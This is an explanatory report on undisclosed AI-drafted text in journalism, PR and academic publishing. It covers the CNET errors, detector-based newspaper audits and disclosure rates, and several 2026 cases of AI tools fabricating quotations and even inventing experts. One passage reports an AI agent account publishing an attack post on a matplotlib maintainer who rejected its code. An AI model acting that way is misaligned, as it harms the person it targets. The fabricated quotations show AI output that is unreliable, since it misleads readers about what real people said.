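# Undisclosed AI drafting in newsrooms and other institutions, and how AI assistants should handle attribution

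## How AI-drafted text comes to carry a human or institutional name

Undisclosed AI drafting means publishing an AI assistant's text under the name of a person or organisation without telling readers. An AI assistant is a language-model system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that writes or edits text on request. Newspapers, magazines, academic journals, consultancies and public bodies have all published such text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 9% of new articles contain some AI-written text. An early case, at the technology news site CNET, had most of the features of later ones.

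### CNET, 2022–23

In November 2022 CNET's personal finance desk began testing a writing tool on basic explainers. CNET (2023) later said that editors outlined each story, the tool produced a draft, and editors expanded and edited the draft before publishing it. CNET's owner, Red Ventures, had built the tool itself. Editors could choose which domains it pulled data from and mix its text with their own, according to The Verge's *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* (2023).

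The desk published 77 of these stories, about 1% of the site's output in that period, under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers learned that "automation technology" had produced an article only if they clicked on the byline, according to The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023). Some CNET staff could not tell which stories the tool had drafted. The editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, told them on a call in January 2023 that CNET had used it "quietly" but not "in secret".

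That month a marketing executive, Gael Breton, pointed out the labels on Twitter. CNET dropped the word "Staff" from the byline, made the notice more prominent and assured readers that an editor with expertise in the subject had checked every story. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) then found three mistakes in one of the stories that Guglielmo had cited as an example.

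The story, which explained compound interest, said that a saver who deposited $10,000 at 3%, compounded yearly, would "earn" $10,300 after one year. The saver would earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. The story also said that interest on a $25,000 car loan at 4% would be a flat $1,000 a year. Borrowers owe interest only on what they have not yet repaid, so the interest on a five-year loan with monthly payments would be about $916 in the first year and less in each later year. The story also said that one-year certificates of deposit, which lock up savings for a fixed term, compound only once, at maturity, but Futurism found banks that compound them daily or monthly.

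CNET corrected the story, audited the rest, and eventually issued corrections on 41 of the 77. Guglielmo called only a small number of these substantial; others dealt with transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording. In a handful of stories, sentences closely resembled text that other sites had published, and either the editor had misused the plagiarism checker or the checker had missed them. CNET paused the tool and gave the responsible editor a co-byline. By February 2024, Wikipedia's editors had stopped rating the site as generally reliable, according to OECD's *CNET Downgraded by Wikipedia After AI-Generated Content Scandal* (2024).

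### How a language model writes

The way language models produce text helps explain why the sentence about earning $10,300 could sound like the work of a competent finance columnist and still be wrong. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* (2026) distinguishes generative AI from other software in that it learns from large datasets instead of being explicitly programmed for its task. A language model learns mostly by practicing prediction. Developers run enormous quantities of text through the model, and at each point it estimates which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. Training then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions.

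The model writes one token at a time. It uses the request and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats. No step requires looking anything up. The training text has only a diffuse effect on the model's billions of numbers, and no index links a phrase to the documents behind it. "You'll earn", followed by the figure that the formula gives, is a probable string of words whether or not the figure represents earnings. The probable continuation is very often true, which is why people find these systems useful, and current models would seldom confuse interest with a balance. But the same process produces both true and false sentences, in the same assured tone. Researchers call fluent output "hallucination" when it is false or its source does not support it.

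A user can narrow the gap by giving the model source material such as a transcript, a report or search results. The output then usually stays closer to that material. However, the model still generates text token by token, and it can paraphrase a document in one sentence and go beyond it in the next without any sign of the change.

It can also reproduce someone else's wording. In January 2026 the New York Times ran a freelance review of the novel *Watching Over Her*, and a reader noticed that it resembled an earlier review in the Guardian. The reviewer, Alex Preston, said he had used an AI tool on his draft and had failed to spot the overlapping language the tool had added. Tobitt (2026) recounts the incident in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases for the trade paper Press Gazette.

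Older newsroom automation does not have this problem. The Associated Press has automated its corporate earnings stories since 2014 by inserting figures into pre-written templates. A templated story can contain a wrong number, but the number comes from a known dataset and a person wrote the words around it. Guglielmo made much the same distinction to CNET's staff when she defended a separate Red Ventures tool that inserted mortgage rates into stories.

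### From request to page

An AI-drafted article usually goes through seven steps: a request, the source material, a draft, a human edit, a byline, publication and, if somebody notices a fault, a correction. Nick Lichtenberg, the business editor of Fortune, has described his process. According to a press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?*, he sometimes starts with his own headline and asks Perplexity or Google's NotebookLM, two assistants that work from web pages or documents, to write something based on it. He moves the draft into the publishing system, edits it, compares it with the original documents and asks companies for comment. One story, on the naming of a new Disney chief executive, took ten minutes to get online. Lichtenberg concedes that magazine fact-checkers are more thorough. He used to share the byline with "Fortune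 Intelligence", Fortune's label for AI-assisted stories, but now typically signs alone because he feels the work is mostly his.

An AI-drafted story depends almost entirely on its human edit, and CNET's experience suggests that editing a model's draft is harder than it looks. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wondered in the Washington Post's report whether the drafts' authoritative tone had made editors less careful. Futurism compared the editors to safety drivers in self-driving cars, who tend to lose focus when they have nothing to do but watch. Gizmodo argued that the work requires unfailing attention at high volume, which people may not be well equipped to give. These are conjectures, since nobody measured how closely CNET's editors read, but they are consistent with the fact that more than half of the supposedly fact-checked stories needed a correction.

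The people involved know very different amounts about how the text was drafted. The user who typed the request has seen the raw draft and can say what changed. The publisher is responsible for the text, but knows about the assistant only if it runs the system itself or the user tells it. Readers see only the byline and the finished article. The people quoted may have had no part in the process, even though words are attributed to them.

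Sometimes the AI text comes from a reporter's sources. Russell and colleagues found an article in the Calexico Chronicle that their detector classed as human-written but that included a quotation with signs of AI writing. They think the reporter probably received the quotation in that form.

### Three routes into print

When a staff writer uses an AI assistant, as Lichtenberg does, one person makes the request, edits the result and signs it, so the publisher has an employee who can answer questions about the text.

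When a newspaper buys text from an outside supplier, the person who knows that AI drafted it is further removed from the person who publishes it. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. A freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had made the list with AI for King Features, which sells content to newspapers. King Features said it had a strict policy against AI-created content and Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI. The Sun-Times ran the section containing the list without any review by its editors and without saying that a third party had produced it.

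Outsourcing also makes it hard to establish afterwards who or what wrote a text. In 2023 Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had run product reviews under invented authors, and two of Futurism's sources said that AI had written the text. The magazine's publisher replied that the reviews came from a contractor, AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that humans wrote and edited all of them.

An institution that runs its own drafting system, as CNET did, has no contributor to blame. Management knows from the start how the text was produced and decides what to tell readers. Failing to tell them is therefore the institution's policy, whereas in the reading-list case it violated policy. An institutional byline is a natural choice because no single person wrote the draft.

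### From spell-checking to full drafting

People more often use an assistant to help with a text than to write all of it. About two-thirds of the writing tasks that people give ChatGPT involve changing text they have supplied, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Of the 17,059 newspaper articles in which Russell and colleagues detected AI, 42.7% combined passages that looked human-written with passages that looked machine-written, though the detector cannot show what the assistant did in them.

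Scholarly publishers have tried to say where on this range an author's duties begin. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from a trade body for academic publishers, sorts uses into nine classes, several of them about figures, data and code. For prose, the important boundary runs between refining language and drafting. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, grades the editing of existing text more finely, from F0 (none) to F4 (restructuring the whole), and grades separately how the text came into being, from G0 (a human wrote it) to G5 (a multi-step pipeline produced it). Put side by side, the two schemes give a rough scale:

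| Use | What the assistant does | STM Association | Xexéo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | Corrects errors | Language refinement | F1–F2 |
| Polishing | Improves the wording of single passages | Language refinement, if the changes stay small | F3 |
| Rewriting | Recasts or reorders the text | Drafting, if significant | F4 |
| Condensing | Writes a shorter version of a longer text | Drafting | No level of its own on either scale |
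| Full drafting | Writes new text from a prompt or outline | Drafting | G2–G5 |

Under the STM Association's 2023 guidelines, authors need not disclose language refinement. Grouping condensing with drafting makes sense because the assistant chooses new words and decides what to leave out, and it can easily drop a qualification that was in the original.

A dispute at the Australian news site Crikey in March 2026 was about where an article fell on this scale. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, said publicly that AI had written much of an article by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, check sense and spelling, suggest subheadings and, in some cases, find better phrasings. The article belongs in the top two rows of the table by her account and near the bottom by Walsh's. Because Crikey's guidelines prohibited AI altogether, it did not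 have to decide between them. It removed the article and three others in the series, and admitted that it had never sent her the guidelines.

Even a carefully assigned position on a scale of AI involvement can miss how the edits are distributed and how AI influenced the ideas. *MixDetect* (2026), a method for estimating AI editing word by word, can give similar overall scores to a text with light changes throughout and a text with a few heavy ones. AI's influence on ideas is even harder to trace. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) notes that writers now use assistants at every stage from planning to reviewing, and Xexéo points out that AI may have shaped an argument even if a human rewrote every sentence.

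Xexéo grades review separately, from E0 (no review) to E4 (independent or multi-stage validation), because a polished text may not have been reviewed. CNET's explainers would score about E3, full human review, if its account is right. The grade records only that somebody read the text, and CNET's corrections suggest that such a review can miss errors.

### False text and unlabelled text

People complained that CNET's stories contained errors and that the site had not plainly told readers what had drafted them. Later cases often involve both problems, but each also occurs without the other. In Tobitt's account of the Crikey affair, the objection was to the undisclosed use of AI, and nobody alleges a factual error. Futurism's *Told You So* quotes a Washington Post editor complaining that one of the paper's podcast features was pushing errors out to the audience "at scale", though the Post had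 openly presented the feature as AI-made.

Russell and colleagues have the best numbers on how often AI drafting and hallucinated claims occur together. They checked by hand 100 articles that their detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second, so most of the AI-labelled articles had none that they could find. AI drafting may not explain the whole difference between the groups, since AI text is more common in smaller newspapers, which may also have fewer people to check it.

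A publisher therefore needs a correction to fix a false statement and a label to disclose who drafted it. CNET changed its byline first, but it left the false claim that savers would earn $10,300 in the newly labelled explainer until Futurism asked about it.

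## How much AI text newspapers publish and how often they say so

The best evidence on how much AI text newspapers publish comes from the audit by Russell and colleagues. Between June 15 and September 15, 2025, they collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers and ran each through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning some passages looked machine-written and others human-written. In total, it flagged 17,059 articles, or 9.1%.

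The team started from an online directory of 6,175 newspapers and kept those whose sites had a working feed of new articles. The sample therefore leaves out print-only papers and leans towards local and regional titles. According to the project's website, AI News Audit (2025), the team has since added articles up to June 12, 2026 and re-scored the collection with a newer version of Pangram. The site's changelog has no new overall percentage, so the 9.1% figure still applies only to the summer of 2025.

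### How a detector works

Developers train AI detectors to classify texts using examples known to be written by people or by language models. A detector's only input is an article's wording, so it relies on habits of style that models show more often than people do. Russell and colleagues saw a few of these habits in the work of individual reporters. One reporter's flagged articles had about 11.5 times as many em dashes as their human-labelled ones, and another's named fewer people and places.

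Pangram divides an article into segments, estimates the probability that a model wrote each one, and combines the estimates into a score and a label. Somebody has to choose the threshold score at which the label changes, and a lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, points out that the error rate also depends on the kind of writing.

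Researchers can estimate how much of a collection of documents is AI-assisted without judging individual texts, as Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. If P describes how often words appear in human writing and Q how often they appear in AI writing, methods of this kind look for the share α at which the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ best fits the collection. They might estimate that 16% of the text is AI-assisted, but they don't identify which parts.

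### Which newspapers, and which articles

Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, but the gap between typical papers was modest. When Russell and colleagues calculated a rate for each newspaper, the median was 2.9% for the smaller papers and 1.8% for the larger ones. The smaller papers' average was 8.5% because some of them published a great deal of AI text, up to 100% of their articles. The difference between large and small papers was statistically significant in a test based on averages but not in one based on rankings. The comparison also includes only 24 large papers, and the circulation figures date mostly from 2019.

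Ownership accounts for some of the clustering. The rate was above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which own many local papers, and below 1% at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, the owner of the Washington Post. Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, a university news report on the audit's first version, gave Boone's rate as 20.9%. Boone's papers used AI across many subjects, and in about two-thirds of their science and technology articles. Advance Publications concentrated its AI use in weather coverage, where Pangram flagged 81% of its articles.

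Across all owners, weather had the highest rate of any topic, at about 28%, followed by science and technology (16%) and health (12%). Rates were lower for war (4%), crime (5%) and religion (5%). Weather made up less than 1% of the sample, so weather articles account for very little of the 9.1%.

The widest gap was between languages. Pangram flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Newspapers may be machine-translating human-written English articles, which the detector then mistakes for AI drafting. To test this, Russell and colleagues had a language model translate 300 articles, 100 from each of Pangram's three categories, into 12 languages. After translation into Spanish, 32 articles lost their flag and only four gained one. Four in 100 human-written articles is much higher than Pangram's usual error rate, but too low to explain a rate of 31%.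 The test covered only one translation model and no human translators.

### Opinion pages

Russell and colleagues also collected 44,803 opinion articles that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post published between August 2022 and September 2025. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of the three papers' opinion articles and 0.71% of their news. It classed about 86% of the flagged articles in both groups as mixed, meaning partly human-written.

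Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Among regular columnists the rate was below 0.5%.

A more recent check suggests that the practice has continued. In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that Pangram had labelled 10 of 310 guest columns in the same three papers as at least 80% AI over the previous month. According to an excerpt published by beSpacific under the same title (2026), another 40 were partly AI-generated. Together these make up 16% of the guest columns. This is not directly comparable with the 4.56% for 2025, which includes staff columnists, who seldom trigger the detector.

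### How many of the flags are wrong

Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, reports a false positive rate of about 0.001% on news, or one human-written article in 100,000. Russell and colleagues cite a test by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas that found a rate of 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had access to ChatGPT, and it flagged 5, or 0.1%.

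The importance of a 0.1% false positive rate depends on how common AI text is. The share of flags that are wrong is roughly the false positive rate divided by the share of articles flagged. That is about 1% in the news collection (0.1 divided by 9.1) and about 10% in the opinion collection, where Pangram flagged just under 1% of articles.

| Collection | Articles | Flagged | Wrong flags expected at 0.1% | Share of flags that are wrong |
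|---|---|---|---|---|
| All news, summer 2025 | 186,507 | 17,059 | 187 | 1% |
| Opinion at three papers, 2022–25 | 44,803 | about 430 | 45 | 10% |
| Opinion at three papers, 2025 only | 7,932 | 267 | 8 | 3% |
| News at the same papers, summer 2025 | 10,129 | about 72 | 10 | 14% |

The same label from the same detector is therefore weaker evidence against a news reporter at the New York Times than against a reporter at a paper where AI text is common. The 0.1% false positive rate is uncertain because it rests on five articles. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04% to 0.23%, and at the upper end about a quarter of opinion flags would be wrong. The comparison between opinion and news is more reliable than any individual flag, since subtracting 0.1 points from both rates still leaves about 4.5% for opinion and 0.6% for news.

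Several of the audit's authors work for Pangram Labs, including its co-founder Bradley Emi, so evidence from other detectors is valuable. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero, a rival product, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero's labels matched Pangram's for 490 of the human-labelled articles but only 392, or 78.4%, of the AI-labelled ones. They suggest that the two detectors treat mixed text differently. However, they counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI, so GPTZero must have labelled the other 108 articles human rather than mixed.

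If GPTZero was right about all of those, the share of news articles that are AI-generated would fall from 5.2% to about 4.1%. But Pangram would then have wrongly flagged more than 1% of all the articles, over ten times its rate in the pre-ChatGPT test. GPTZero more likely missed most of them. Some doubt remains, because the pre-ChatGPT test used polished opinion writing from three national papers, most of the audit concerns local news, and detectors can do worse on other material. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, ran an open version of Pangram on web pages and reported that the detector flagged about 1.1% of .com pages crawled in early 2021.

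### How often newspapers disclose it

Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any statement telling readers about the AI use. Seven of the articles (3.5%) had one. Allowing for chance, the rate among all flagged articles is probably between about 2% and 7%. The first version of the audit reported five disclosures in 100 articles, and the abstract of the July 2026 conference version still gives that figure.

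They also searched the 200 newspapers' websites for AI policies. Their table lists 12 papers that allow AI under stated conditions, two that prohibit it and 186 with no public policy. Their text says that only 12 have any public policy, apparently omitting the two with bans. Both of those two had published an article that Pangram flagged, which could mean that somebody broke the rule or that the detector was wrong.

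The other 193 articles are not all cases of concealment. In some of the mixed articles, the assistant may only have polished the prose, which many disclosure rules exempt. Some newspapers may also have unpublished internal rules. But more than half of the flagged articles in the full news collection were classified as entirely AI-generated, and light polishing is unlikely to explain those.

Russell and colleagues also followed ten reporters who had begun their careers before ChatGPT and had at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025. Of the 20,132 articles they collected from these reporters, Pangram flagged virtually none from before ChatGPT's release, 15.7% from 2023 and 40.4% from 2025. One reporter had 519 flagged articles out of 576 in 2025. An unusual personal style could not explain the increase, since Pangram had rarely flagged the same reporters' earlier work. None of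 the ten told readers about using AI. They are not typical reporters, because the team chose them for their flagged articles, but they show how much AI text a reporter can publish without disclosing it.

Newsrooms can disclose AI drafting in routine work. A weather story on PennLive, an Advance site, ended with a note that "Generative AI was used to produce an initial draft of this story" and that staff had reviewed and edited the draft (Tobitt, 2025, *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*).

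### Errors in the flagged articles

Russell and colleagues found a hallucinated claim in 41% of AI-labelled articles and 5% of human-labelled ones, a gap too large to be chance. Each sample had 100 articles, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 51% for AI-labelled articles and from 2% to 11% for human-labelled ones.

Some of the errors would have been easy to catch. The LA Sentinel reported that 52% of adult women in the United States were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The correct figure is 19%. The Advocate-Messenger, in an article about its own history, said it printed five days a week when it actually printed twice a week. Other errors were quotations that did not match the record of a meeting.

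Thin staffing at small papers, inexperienced reporters or pressure to publish quickly may account for part of the gap. Comparing flagged and unflagged articles by the same reporters, or at least from the same newspapers, would separate these effects from the effects of AI. Russell and colleagues also checked only articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated or human-written, so the 41% does not apply to mixed articles.

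### What journalists report

Journalists' own accounts suggest that AI use is far more common than AI drafting. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms* reports a broadly representative survey of 1,004 British journalists by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford. More than half (56%) used AI for work at least once a week, and only 16% had never used it. The most common task was transcription, for which 49% used AI at least monthly, compared with 30% for grammar checking and copy-editing and only 10% for writing first drafts of articles.

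The survey's 10% is a share of journalists, while the audit's 9.1% is a share of articles, so the two can't be compared directly. In the survey, a journalist who drafts one article a month with AI counts as much as one who drafts fifty. In the American audit, only 1,453 of 34,608 named writers, or about 4%, had any flagged articles. The flagged articles must therefore either come disproportionately from a small group of heavy users or carry no individual's name.

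Survey results also depend on who is asked and what the question is. Russell and colleagues cite a 2025 Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of journalists in more than 70 countries, mainly in the global south, in which about a third said they generated text with AI. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by the public relations company Cision. A fifth said they did not use AI, down from a third a year earlier. Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc* reports that among publishers, half used AI only internally and 38% also used it to create content.

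In these surveys, journalists report using AI more often for editing than for drafting, which helps explain the large number of mixed articles. The surveys cannot measure how much AI text ends up in print.

### Press releases

Companies and public bodies use AI for their announcements much more than newspapers appear to use it for news. Liang and colleagues applied their word-pattern method to 537,413 corporate press releases. They estimated that by September 2024, language models produced about 24% of the text in releases on Newswire and 16% on PR Newswire, two distribution services. For press releases by United Nations country teams, the estimate was 14%. The method also attributed 2–3% of the text in corporate releases to AI before ChatGPT existed, so a small part of the later figures is probably error.

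*Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026), written for Pangram Labs, reports that 48% of releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text, about double the rate a year earlier. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 16% for 2024, because Aerts counted releases that contained any AI text, while Liang and colleagues estimated AI's share of all the text. A release with one AI paragraph out of six counts in full under the first method and as a sixth under the second. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) surveyed people, so its figure is a share of professionals.

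Some of this text reaches newspaper readers through quotations, as it probably did in the Calexico Chronicle. In the newspaper audit, 30,462 articles contained a quotation long enough for Pangram to score. Pangram flagged at least one quotation in 1,376 of them, and in 973 of those it had not flagged the article itself. It is less reliable on short passages, so these counts are uncertain.

### Academic journals

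Academic journals offer a test of whether disclosure rules work, because so many have them. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use and 27 banned it. It also estimated the AI share of the writing in 5.2 million papers, mainly from the abstracts, and found that this share grew at much the same pace in journals with and without an AI policy.

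Disclosure was even rarer in academic papers than in newspapers. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI writing assistance. The rate reached 0.43% in early 2025. About two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is close to the share of all the journals that had one (roughly 70%), so this is little evidence that the policies encouraged disclosure. Many policies were recent, however, and papers take months to publish, so any effect may not have appeared yet.

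He and Bu calculate that, in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. This ratio is approximate. Their method estimates the AI share of a body of text and cannot identify which papers used AI. They searched for disclosures only in methods sections and acknowledgments, but a few journals ask authors to report AI use in a cover letter or submission form, which readers never see. Some of the detected use may also be language polishing that authors did not have to report. Correcting for these problems could shrink the gap between use and disclosure considerably, but probably would not close it.

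*AI and the research assistant* reports little overlap between disclosure and detection in one collection of economics working papers. Only about one in eight papers flagged by a strict detector disclosed AI use, and only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use were flagged. Authors may disclose using AI to clean data or write code even if they wrote all the prose themselves, so the second figure does not necessarily mean the detector failed.

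### Why the figures differ

Most of the apparent disagreement disappears once it is clear what each figure counts:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles with a flag, summer 2025 | 9.1% |
| *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms* | UK journalists who use AI for first drafts at least monthly | 10% |
| Liang and colleagues | AI share of text on PR Newswire, September 2024 | 16% |
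| Aerts | PR Newswire releases containing AI text, June 2026 | 48% |
| PR Newswire | Communications staff who use AI to craft releases, 2025 | 57% |
| He and Bu | Journal papers that disclose AI writing help, early 2025 | 0.43% |

Estimates of how much text is AI-written also depend on the age of the text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that one in ten of the 10,000 web pages Pew sampled in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. Many of the sampled pages were older than ChatGPT, and among those published after its release the share was 35%. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) cites the company Graphite, which sampled only articles and listicles and found that about half of the new ones since early 2025 were mainly AI-generated. American newspapers published relatively little AI text in 2025 by comparison,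 although their readers had almost no way of telling which articles contained it.

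## How invented quotations get into print

Some of the hallucinated claims in the American newspaper audit were quotations that did not match what the person had said. The audit could not show how these quotations got into the articles. Several cases from 2026 are more informative because the writers or their employers explained what had happened. None of these writers seems to have asked an assistant to make anything up.

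An invented quotation usually starts when a writer asks an assistant to summarize a real document, such as a blog post or report, or to pull useful passages from it. The assistant returns sentences close to the original in meaning but not in wording. The writer pastes them into their notes in quotation marks, either because the assistant supplied the marks or because the writer assumed the text was verbatim. Later the writer moves them into the article, and nobody checks them against the document.

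The wording of a quotation can change because the model generates it token by token, like any other text. When the request includes the source, the exact next word is usually very probable, and models can often reproduce long passages perfectly. But a smoother phrase may be nearly as probable, and once the model has produced one different word, the rest of the sentence may follow from that word instead of from the source. Quotation marks don't prevent this, because they are tokens too and make speech-like text more probable without switching the model into a copying mode.

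### A paraphrase in the notes

On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, and the account had then published a post attacking him. The story presented quotations as coming from Shambaugh's blog post about the episode, including a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". That sentence does not appear on the blog, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and Shambaugh said he had never spoken to Ars Technica.

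Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who wrote the story with Kyle Orland, took responsibility. In his statement, reproduced in Aftermath's *story about ai being mean gets pulled because journalist used ai*, he said he had been ill and was adding material from the blog post to an existing draft. He first tried to extract verbatim passages for his outline with an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool would not process the post, which Edwards attributed to its content rules because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. He then failed to check the quotations in his outline notes against the blog, and Orland trusted that they were accurate.

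Techdirt explains the first tool's failure differently, saying it returned an error because Shambaugh's site blocks AI crawlers. Either way, if Edwards pasted in the text as he described, ChatGPT had Shambaugh's exact words and the quotations still came out wrong. He had also asked ChatGPT about a refusal and, by his account, had not asked for quotations. A paraphrase may have been a good answer to his question, and it became a fabricated quotation only when he treated it as Shambaugh's wording.

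Ars Technica retracted the story and later fired Edwards. Editor-in-chief Ken Fisher wrote in the *Editor's Note* (2026) that a review of recent work had found no other cases. Edwards said that he and Orland had written the text of the article themselves. A label for AI-drafted articles would therefore not have warned readers about this one.

Peter Vandermeersch made a similar mistake repeatedly. He was a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, had run the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis, and wrote a newsletter about journalism as a Mediahuis fellow. In March 2026 NRC reported that the journalist Menno van den Bos had found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 newsletter posts. Seven people told NRC they had not made the statements he attributed to them, according to a Guardian report excerpted in *Senior European journalist suspended over AI-generated quotes* (Stephens,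 2026).

Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate. The tools included ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google product. Tobitt identifies the Google product as Gemini, while OECD's *Senior Journalist Suspended for Publishing AI-Generated Fake Quotes* (2026) calls it "Google Notebook". Late in 2025 he had noticed that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, but he had not corrected them. Mediahuis suspended him.

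Vandermeersch also said that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted disagreed in *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), an essay for the Columbia Journalism Review. Vandermeersch had attributed quotations to eight people in a post about the magazine's "Journalism 2050" issue. The essayist, whose supposed quotation was about "immersive knowledge", searched for anything they might have said on the subject and found nothing to paraphrase.

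This objection seems right, and it distinguishes two faults that Vandermeersch's apology treats as one. If an assistant rewords a sentence but keeps its meaning, the writer can fix the error by removing the quotation marks. That isn't enough when the person never expressed the idea, because the text still makes a false claim about what they think.

### A summary presented as a transcript

On April 14, 2026, the New York Times reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority in parliament. Some Conservative members had joined his Liberals, and the article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, denouncing them. The reporter, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. A Times spokesperson told Cyca (2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*) that the tool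 had returned links to a video of a speech, along with supposed transcriptions from it. The published quotation was the tool's summary of Poilievre's comments.

The Times later replaced it with a real passage:

| | Original article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | A speech in March | A speech in April |
| The defectors | "these turncoats" | "a member of Parliament" who "switches parties" |
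| What should happen | "they should resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow" | "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out" |
| How he puts it | As a demand | As "my personal opinion" |

In the false passage, Poilievre tells particular politicians to resign at once, whereas in the real one he proposes a general power for voters, which is a milder statement and a different policy. However, the Times chose the real passage as a replacement, and the tool may have been summarising a different one. In their note, as quoted by Willison (2026), the editors said only that Poilievre had not called the defectors turncoats "in that speech", so he may have used the word elsewhere.

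A reader called Iris looked through Poilievre's March speeches, couldn't find the line, and raised the problem on the social network Bluesky the day after publication. The Times corrected the article on May 1. Its spokesperson said the correction was delayed because the reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly. By then the quotation had also been printed on page A7 of the paper, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

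Edwards had lost track of which words were Shambaugh's. Stevis-Gridneff's mistake is easier to understand, because the tool presented the text as a transcript and a link made it look checkable, but watching the speech would still have exposed the error.

### A summary of nothing

In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article about a report by the country's official economic advisers, who had compared purifying drinking water with banning pesticides to keep it clean. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) reported in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*, an article for a Norwegian trade magazine, that the journalist had used an internal AI tool, contrary to the paper's guidelines. According to Tobitt, the tool was asked to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but nobody had included that article in the request, and the tool made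 up quotations.

It also supplied the experts. A journalist at another Danish paper, Information, could not find two of the three professors quoted. The third was a real researcher, but he worked at a different university and had not spoken to Berlingske. Berlingske removed a seven-paragraph section. Something similar may have happened at the Norwegian news agency NTB, which withdrew a story about a security report by the telecoms company Telenor. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1265*, the story reportedly contained five fabricated quotations and a "security director" who does not exist.

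A person asked to summarise a missing article would ask to see it. A language model may do so too, and developers train models to. But in the text that models learn from, a summary usually follows a request for one, so a plausible summary is always among the likely continuations. The topic of the request is enough for a model to guess what a professor of water technology might think.

The same Berlingske article also misquoted the advisers' report, though much more subtly. In the printed version, purification would have to become very cheap before it was economically preferable to a ban. Berlingske left out five Danish words from the middle of the sentence, meaning "despite uncertainty about both estimates", and the opening, which attributed the observation to the advisers' chairmanship. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) gives the original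 sentence.

An external consultant then reviewed the journalist's other articles since the start of the year and found small errors in four, none connected with AI. The journalist returned to work in June.

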